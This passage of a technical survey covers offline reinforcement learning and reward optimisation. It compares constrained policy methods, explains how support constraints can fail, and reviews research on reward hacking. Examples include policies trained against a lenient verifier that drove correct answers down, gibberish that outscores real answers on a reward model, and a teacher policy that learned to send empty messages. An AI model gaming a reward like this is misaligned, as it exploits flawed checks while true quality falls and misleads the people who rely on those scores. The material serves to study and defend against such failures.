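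ReFORM needs no penalty weight, and Zhang and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters throughout. They tested it on 40 OGBench tasks, which cover four environments with five tasks and two datasets each. In each environment, an expert policy produced the clean dataset and a poor, noisy policy produced the other. They ran each method with three seeds and 32 test episodes per seed. The table shows scores averaged over the five tasks, where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest returns of any method on a task.

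| Environment | Data | ReFORM | DSRL | FQL, tuned weight | FQL, a tenth of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | Clean | 71 | 82 | 78 | 3 |
| antmaze-large | Noisy | 72 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| cube-single | Clean | 93 | 67 | 79 | 62 |
| cube-single | Noisy | 99 | 34 | 66 | 96 |
| cube-double | Clean | 85 | 41 | 27 | 14 |
| cube-double | Noisy | 60 | 80 | 6 | 30 |
| scene | Clean | 83 | 91 | 80 | 28 |
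| scene | Noisy | 80 | 30 | 60 | 95 |

ReFORM had the best or tied-for-best score on 23 of the 40 tasks. Its overall average was 81, compared with 53 for DSRL and 49 for FQL with the tuned weight. The other methods' settings came from earlier work on the clean datasets, and nobody retuned them for the noisy ones, which exaggerates ReFORM's lead there. But even with the better of its two weights in each row, FQL would average only 68, so ReFORM's advantage is more than convenience. Its training took about twice as long as FQL's.

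Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced DSRL in 2025. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a Gaussian policy chooses the generator's noise, and a fixed bound limits each coordinate. The bound was 0.5 on cube-single and 1.5 on cube-double. The generator's noise ordinarily follows N(0, 1), so 38 per cent of the draws for each coordinate fall within the first bound and 87 per cent within the second. A bound of 0.5 therefore excludes much of the noise that was common in the generator's training, along with the actions that noise would have produced.

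When DSRL learns offline, it also trains a second value function that scores noise instead of actions. Im and colleagues object that this function can have accurate values but misleading gradients. For example, if the true value of noise z is z, the estimate z + 0.01 sin(1000z) stays within 0.01 of the true value, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11 instead of staying at 1. Their method, Latent Policy Steering, instead passes the gradient of the ordinary value function back through a one-step generator to the noise. ReFORM does the same through its one-step network.

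In Im and colleagues' OGBench tests, Latent Policy Steering consistently beat two methods that penalise distance from the data, and DSRL did badly on cube-double. But in Yang and colleagues' results, DSRL had the best cube-double score. Im and colleagues had rebuilt DSRL with a flow model and made it plan five actions at a time, so the difference may come from the implementation.

Latent Policy Steering confines the noise to the surface of a sphere of radius √d, because Gaussian noise with d coordinates nearly always lies close to that distance from the centre when d is large. This shrinks the generator's range, since the sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it and a smooth network maps it to a set with no volume. If the action were a single number, the sphere would be two points and the robot could make only two movements. With dozens of coordinates, the set the network produces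 can still pass close to most of the data.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that ReFORM's actions stay within the exact support of the imitation model, and they conclude that the policy avoids out-of-distribution actions. This follows only if the imitation model's support matches that of the data. They acknowledge that the policy inherits any out-of-distribution errors the imitation model makes.

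When the data form separate clusters, a model that maps noise from a ball continuously to actions can't avoid some error. A ball is connected, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. So if the model can produce actions in two clusters, it can also produce actions along some path between them, even if the data contain no actions there. The same is true for Gaussian noise, and for noise on a sphere in two or more dimensions.

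Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, with sideways movements spread evenly over [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. An imitation model turns noise drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] into a movement. A perfect model would jump from −0.9 to 0.9 at the middle of the noise range, but a continuous network has to cross the gap. If it crosses as the noise goes from −0.01 to 0.01, it produces a movement in the gap 1 per cent of the time. The density is 0.0056 in the gap and about 2.5 in the clusters, so for ε = 0.05 the gap is outside the model's ε-support but inside its exact support.

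Ordinary sampling from the imitation model would hit the obstacle about once in 100 attempts. If the value function overestimates the value of movement 0, which has no records, training the noise generator can move all the noise to the middle of the range. The policy then always drives into the obstacle, even though the containment theorem still holds.

Zhang and colleagues' ablation also indicates that the benefit of the ball does not come from containment in the exact support alone. They replaced the uniform noise in both flow models with Gaussian noise and removed the boundary correction. This version still satisfies the containment theorem, since the Gaussian's exact support includes every possible noise value, but it went far out of distribution and learned nothing. With the ball, every region is equally common in the imitation model's training, so the noise generator can't produce noise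 that was rare in that training.

Training could restrict how often the policy acts in the gap by limiting how far the noise can concentrate. If the density of the steered noise never exceeds c times that of the original noise, the share of actions in the gap can't exceed c times its original share. In the example, c = 20 would cap this share at 20 per cent. Another option is to calculate the model's density at each action with the change-of-variables formula and exclude actions whose density is below ε. This would exclude the whole gap in the example, but it would again require an accurate density.

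### Relaxing the constraint

How strict a constraint should be depends on the quality of the data. Zhang and colleagues ran FQL with three penalty weights and changed nothing else, so their results can be compared directly. The scores below are averages over all four environments.

| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| FQL, ten times the tuned weight | 35 | 7 |
| FQL, tuned weight | 66 | 33 |
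| FQL, a tenth of the tuned weight | 26 | 70 |
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |

Reducing the weight on FQL's distance penalty to a tenth lowered the average by 40 points with clean data but raised it by 37 with noisy data. A strong distance penalty hurts performance when the recorded actions are poor, because it keeps the policy close to them. Since FQL's penalty limits distance, these figures do not measure how much an ε-support constraint reduces performance. ReFORM's scores suggest that a policy can choose freely among the generator's actions on poor data without losing the benefit of good data.

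Mao and colleagues varied the size of their neighbourhoods and found that moderate ones performed best. Very small neighbourhoods, which allow little beyond the recorded actions, did worse, and the largest made the value estimates diverge in some runs. After discarding part of the AntMaze data, they found that reasonably large neighbourhoods became important for good performance. Some freedom to leave the recorded actions was therefore useful, but these tests do not establish whether the better actions lay outside the behaviour policy's ε-support or lay inside it but were missing from a small sample.

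A single formula can represent different degrees of relaxation. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive the policy

π(a) ∝ μ(a)ʷ · exp(R(a)/β).

When w = 1, this is exponential tilting. Increasing w moves the policy towards the most common actions, and decreasing it reduces the influence of the reference's frequencies. With β = 2 and the recorded actions in the table, C's probability is 7 per cent when w = 2, 27 per cent when w = 1, and 61 per cent when w = 0.

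When w = 0, the reference has no effect in the formula, although Han and colleagues describe this setting as a support constraint. If the formula included the unrecorded actions, D would get 52 per cent. Their algorithm excludes D by training only on recorded actions, each weighted by the inverse of its estimated frequency. An action estimated to occur once in 1,000 records therefore gets a weight of 1,000, so an error in its estimated value or frequency can have a large effect. The algorithm adjusts w during training to keep the average log density above a limit that the developer chooses.

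Relaxing the constraint is safer once the policy can collect new data, because that data can correct its overestimates. Wu and colleagues trained SPOT offline on the AntMaze tasks, then let it act for a million steps while gradually reducing its penalty to a fifth of the original weight. Its average score rose from 61 to 95, while IQL's rose from 63 to 82 in the same test. A policy trained with the only-support constraint, also with a gradually weaker penalty, improved from 61 to 96. These results don't separate the effect of new data from that of a weaker constraint, because neither paper reports a run with new data and a constant penalty.

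## What can go wrong when a policy generates outside the support?

A policy that generates outside the reference's support relies on value estimates that cannot be checked against its data. In offline learning, these estimates can grow without limit. In language models, the typical failure is that a bad response gets a high reward. Some of these failures also occur inside the support, so staying inside it does not by itself make a policy safe.

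### Runaway value estimates

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They did not constrain the policy's actions, and it earned negative returns while its value estimates rose so high that the paper plots their logarithms. Larger datasets did not fix the problem.

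Suppose a robot arm has records of only one movement, which is 5 centimetres long, always leads back to the same state and never earns a reward, so its true value is zero. The network estimates a movement's value as w times its length, with w starting slightly above zero. If the policy can choose any movement up to 5.5 centimetres, it picks 5.5, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the target for the recorded movement is 0.99 × 5.5w. Fitting 5w to this target multiplies w by 1.089, and after 100 rounds the estimate is about 5,000 times its initial value. More records of the same movement would not help, because training would fit them to the same inflated target. If the policy could choose only the recorded movement, each round would multiply w by 0.99, and the estimate would shrink towards zero.

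An unfamiliar action can also take the system to an unfamiliar state, where the policy has had no training. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, compared the states that several trained policies reached on HalfCheetah. Two common offline methods tended to reach extremely low-value states outside the data. The paper's method, which trains the policy to return from slightly altered states to valuable recorded ones, stayed almost entirely within the data. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an unfamiliar state and the policy cannot find its way back, 63 per cent of 100-step episodes will end in one. Constraining actions does not remove this risk completely, because a gust of wind or a person bumping into a robot can also put it in an unfamiliar state.

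### Actions with no data

Even without a neural network or a long chain of decisions, missing data can mislead a learner. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied one-step problems such as recommending a product to a user. A common way to evaluate a new policy π from old records is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which averages

reward × π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

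over the records. The estimate is correct on average if μ gives a positive probability to every action that π might take. If μ never takes an action, the action never appears in the sum, so IPS in effect counts its reward as zero.

In the table of recorded actions from the first section, action D has a true value of 3 and no records. IPS therefore gives a policy that always chooses D an estimate of 0, however many records there are of the other actions. If every reward were 10 lower, A, B, C and D would be worth −6, −5, −3 and −7. The estimate for D would still be 0, so D would appear to be the best action even though it is the worst of the four.

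Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence of a policy as the share of its choices that μ never makes. This is the share outside the reference's exact support. Their main theorem states that, for rewards between r_min and r_max, learning with IPS can select a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) × (the largest support divergence of any policy considered),

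even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions 60 per cent of the time and each costs 1, IPS leaves out the −0.6 and rates the two policies equal.

The proof does not cover that example. It assigns the lowest reward to recorded actions and the highest to unrecorded ones, which works only if the lowest reward is not negative. Swapping the two rewards repairs the proof when rewards are never positive. When rewards can have either sign, the theorem can fail. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and the only choices are μ and one policy with a support divergence of 0.5. The IPS estimate for that policy can be off by at most 0.5, so the loss cannot reach the value of 1 given by the theorem. The underlying problem remains in every case, because the records would be identical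 whether D is worth 3 or 30. Only an assumption, such as that similar actions have similar values, can distinguish the two possibilities.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies: forbidding unrecorded actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and limiting the support divergence of the learned policy. They found the last particularly effective. It is also easy to apply, since the average of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over the records estimates the share of π's choices that μ supports. However, the estimate is unreliable when π favours actions that μ rarely takes. If π always takes an action that μ takes once in a million times, the correct share is 1, but the estimate will be 0 in 99 per cent of datasets with 10,000 records and 100 in most of the others.

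### Over-optimising a learned reward

Optimising against a learned reward model often improves true quality up to a point and then reduces it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls that point the hacking threshold.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. For best-of-N, they fitted the gold reward with the curve d(c₁ − c₂d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The gold reward rises until d = c₁/(2c₂) and then falls. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested, according to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026).

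Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The theory behind the experiment limits the gain in gold reward to

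σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises that limit by only 37 per cent.

The measured peaks did rise slowly. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation across ten models, compared with 80 per cent for a curve in √M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. In the theory, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder cannot reduce the expected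 gold reward. A fall requires a proxy with systematic errors that optimisation can exploit.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. A model was trained with GRPO, the algorithm used for ProRL, against a program that accepted some incorrect answers. After training on only 320 responses, the acceptance rate had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs changed in the same direction.

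This failure did not require leaving the support, because 56 per cent of the accepted answers were already wrong before training. Reweighting alone does not explain it either, because tilting by acceptance keeps accepted answers in their original proportions. If the program accepts every correct answer, as the figures suggest, tilting could not have lowered accuracy on any question. Gradient training probably amplified the most common kind of accepted answer and made the others less likely, as in the three-response example earlier.

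Selection can go wrong in robots too. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 candidate movements from a fixed policy, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and executed the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They added errors to the simulator, such as noise in object positions with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The table gives results over 60 tasks, averaged over three kinds of error.

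| | One sample | Best of 75, flawed simulator | Best of 75, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule violated | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selection with a flawed simulator still achieved, on average, only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On some tasks, adding candidates appeared to make results worse. With a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion on one group of tasks involving simulated people fell from 82 per cent (41 of 50 episodes) with 30 candidates to 70 per cent (35 of 50) with 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues selected this group because it illustrated the effect, and the fall in safe completion could be chance.

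Choosing randomly among the high-scoring candidates, with a preference for the highest, reduced the damage. It raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent under one kind of error, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent under another. These figures use the best of four settings for each kind of error, so they are somewhat optimistic. For language models, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking when quality is measured by win rate.

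### Is gradient steering worse than selection?

In theory, gradient steering should exploit a reward model's errors more than best-of-N does. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so it is very unlikely to select an extremely rare output that the reward model scores wrongly, whereas a gradient can lead directly to one.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, while gibberish from the more successful search averaged 43.8. All 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so optimisation can find high-scoring gibberish even though unfamiliar text does not usually score highly.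 The search used only the model's scores, so this kind of failure does not require access to gradients.

Direct comparisons of steering and selection are less conclusive. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that image generators trained on reward gradients are more susceptible to reward hacking. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) lists brittle gradients among the causes of over-optimisation, but it also lists training objectives that tend to concentrate on a few kinds of output.

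*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that gradient methods achieved higher rewards than best-of-N on every benchmark. It used a separate judge to check for over-optimisation, which on one benchmark gave the paper's own method 4.22 and an earlier gradient method 4.19. But the judge scored only gradient methods, so its scores can't show whether their higher rewards over best-of-N reflect better outputs. The higher GPT-4 win rates that Xu and colleagues reported for steering are some evidence that it does more than exploit errors in the proxy reward. A fairer test would run a gradient method and best-of-N until they reached the same proxy reward, then have an independent judge compare the quality of their outputs.

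### What tests of the reference can miss

Suppose developers sample 10,000 responses from a reference model and find no harmful ones. They can then be 95 per cent confident, by the sampling bound given earlier, that at most about 0.03 per cent of the model's responses are harmful. The table shows how high this share could be after steering.

| Procedure | Largest increase | Upper limit on harmful share |
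|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.03% |
| Best of 75 | 75 | 2.2% |
| Tilting, reward range 5, β = 1 | 148 | 4.4% |
| Tilting, reward range 5, β = 0.5 | 22,000 | 100% |
| Transport | No limit | 100% |

These worst cases occur only if the reward model prefers harmful responses, which is the situation a safety test is supposed to cover. The original test still provides useful information about best-of-75, but no guarantee for transport.

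Khattar and colleagues tested a banana-placement task with a simulated arm that responded too weakly. With 5 candidates, 4 of 10 episodes violated a safety rule, and with 50 candidates, 8 of 10 did. Ten episodes per setting are too few for a precise estimate, but the example illustrates why test results from one setting may not hold at another. All 10 episodes completed the task at both settings, so a test that measured only task completion would not have detected the increase in violations.

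Activation steering raises the same problem for language models. Since Mishra and colleagues could not find prompts that reproduced the steered hidden states, testing the unsteered model on more prompts might never show how the steered model behaves.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model whose errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

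The learned reward equals the true utility plus an error. Kwa and colleagues raise the total probability of all outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t. Each of these outputs has a reward above t, so for large t the average reward rises by at least about c. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference for c = 10 under two reference distributions, in which the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and e^(−t) respectively.

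| Threshold t | Policy's share above t | KL cost, heavy tail 1/t³ | KL cost, light tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy's divergence from the reference can approach zero without shrinking the gain in reward. A policy this close to the reference behaves almost identically to it, so if true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. The learned reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high without any real improvement.

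The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. At a threshold of 10,000, the relevant outputs have a total probability of one in a trillion under the reference, so a method that learns from samples would practically never draw one. A method that follows gradients might still reach them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

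Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 language model responses looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. They also searched for high-scoring text, but using the best result in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. This evidence is limited, since 16,000 samples provide little information about events with a probability of one in a trillion, and Zhang and colleagues later searched a different model and found much larger errors.

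A KL penalty might still stop a policy from exploiting even those errors. If a policy produced the gibberish in 1 per cent of its responses and GPT-5's answers otherwise, its average reward would rise by only 0.26. If the gibberish had 1,000 tokens and the reference gave each a probability of one in 100,000, it would add about 115 nats to the KL divergence. But the gibberish contained repeated fragments, and language models often give repeated patterns higher probability, so the actual increase could be much smaller.

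Kwa and colleagues give a more hopeful theorem, that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is light-tailed by their definition, and utility independently follows N(0, 1). For β above 1, the best policy has average utility 1/β, which is always below 1, and average error β/(β − 1). At β = 1.1 these are 0.91 and 11. For β of 1 or less there is no best policy, because the reward from larger errors always exceeds their KL penalty. The theorem holds if both tails are thinner than every exponential, as Gaussian tails are.

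Independence between error and utility is also a strong assumption. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, utility follows N(0, 1), and the reward model makes errors only on outputs with utility between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models appear light-tailed.

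Two remedies target the tail directly. The first caps the reward, but this can remove information that matters. In a trading system, for instance, a large loss and a ruinous one could receive the same capped reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/μ over the policy's outputs. For the heavy tail in the table, it is 13.8 at a threshold of 10,000 and 18.4 at 1,000,000, so the penalty rises with the threshold instead of vanishing. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this kind of divergence prevents unlimited growth in the learned reward, although a bounded learned reward can still be wrong.

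*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that maximising some imperfect rewards improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This is a reason to restrict how hard a policy optimises, whether or not its errors have heavy tails.

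### Imitators that allow for the unprecedented

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the reference policy itself. A careful imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. A policy can then make such an action common while staying close to the imitator. This matters because developers often treat a base model as a stand-in for the people whose text it learned from.

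A small KL divergence from the imitator does not prevent a policy from taking actions that people never take. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is about 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every program that could explain its data and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that predicts human behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then switches to maximising reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. This is the same difficulty as with action D, except that the missing data concern a situation instead of an action.

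If describing the event and the switch takes n extra bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first. Following it therefore adds at most n log 2 nats of KL divergence over the policy's whole lifetime, or about 21 nats for n = 30. More data would help only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The next experiment used a real language model to test for a similar effect. Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a policy trained from Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The policy received a higher reward when a second model rated the student's replies as more positive. The policy's KL divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 nats per conversation in one set of runs and 20 in another.

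The trained teacher often sent empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so exchanging empty messages reliably earned reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, because once the conversation contained several, Mixtral itself predicted more. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat policy in 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat policy in 84.7 per cent.

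If a policy always shows a behaviour within a 10-nat limit, the base model must show it in at least one in 22,000 conversations on average. With a 20-nat limit, the minimum is one in 485 million, so a test of the base model with a million conversations could miss behaviour that the trained policy shows every time. A probability threshold on each token would have to block one of the early silences, because the later ones are probable given what came before.

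As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives an action a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people it imitates. This condition is very likely to hold with suitable settings.

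Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Their main theorem also applies to an idealised algorithm that no real system implements. Their experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect a base model into simple, inhuman behaviour at a small KL penalty, but it does not establish that the policies with the highest reward are always simple. The failure it produced, an unresponsive teacher, is also mild.

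### Harm inside the support and value outside it

The base model could produce the silent teacher's behavior, but real teachers probably don't behave that way. A language model's exact support contains every possible string, so it is much wider than the range of things people write. A policy can therefore stay within the model's support and still produce text that no person would write.

People also produce harmful outputs, and a base model can learn them directly. A robot's records may include collisions, and a support constraint permits any action that is common enough in the data. The wrong answers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* were common before training began.

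But some of the best outputs may lie outside the support. Sachdeva and colleagues note that a recommender system with a large catalogue may have tried only a small share of its products with any given kind of user. If the best product is among the untried ones, a support constraint excludes it, even if records from similar users suggest it would do well. Xu and colleagues designed a toy experiment in which the best actions lay outside the data, and steering found them. Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping a superhuman system close to human behaviour could limit what it achieves.

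The value function's accuracy where the policy operates matters most, and developers can extend the region where it is accurate. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for responses that fooled leading reward models, then added them to the training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit and produced better policies.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) further trained a reward model to give cautious scores to responses it might overrate. Policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one when trained with the ordinary reward model, but did better without the penalty when trained with the pessimistic one. This suggests that a more reliable reward model can sometimes replace a constraint on the policy, at least for the kinds of error that the reward model's training covered.

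### Detecting a departure

Low density under a model of the reference is a useful warning that an output is unfamiliar, but some unfamiliar outputs have high density. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. The centre of the 100-coordinate Gaussian described earlier is a simple example of the same problem.

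Another approach is to train several value functions on the same data and check whether they disagree. Suppose five networks value the unrecorded action D at 8, 7, 2, 9 and 4. Their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.9. A rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the average values D at 3.1, well below C's estimate of 6.8, so the policy avoids D. But if all five networks extrapolate in the same way and give values near 8, the penalty is small and the policy picks D. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. It also notes that their cost makes them impractical for many organisations, which typically train only one reward model per domain.

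A simulator can check each movement a robot proposes before the robot executes it. Khattar and colleagues measured how often such a check failed when the simulated positions of objects were noisy. They discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted would break a safety rule, then chose the remaining one with the best task score. This method selected an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates, and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates at the same saved states. The decisions came from 400 episodes with at most 40 decisions each, so the method chose an unsafe movement in at least 0.6 and 1.0 per cent of decisions, respectively.

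The number of misses rose because each extra candidate is another chance for an unsafe movement to both pass the check and get the highest task score. No rule that uses only the simulator's own predictions can remove these cases, so detection gets harder as selection gets stronger, unless the detector has information that the selection process lacks.

False alarms add up in the same way. With 40 decisions per episode and independent errors, a detector that wrongly stops the robot in 1 per cent of safe decisions will interrupt a third of all safe episodes. To interrupt only 5 per cent of them, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.13 per cent per decision, and raising the alarm threshold that far will usually make it miss more real failures.
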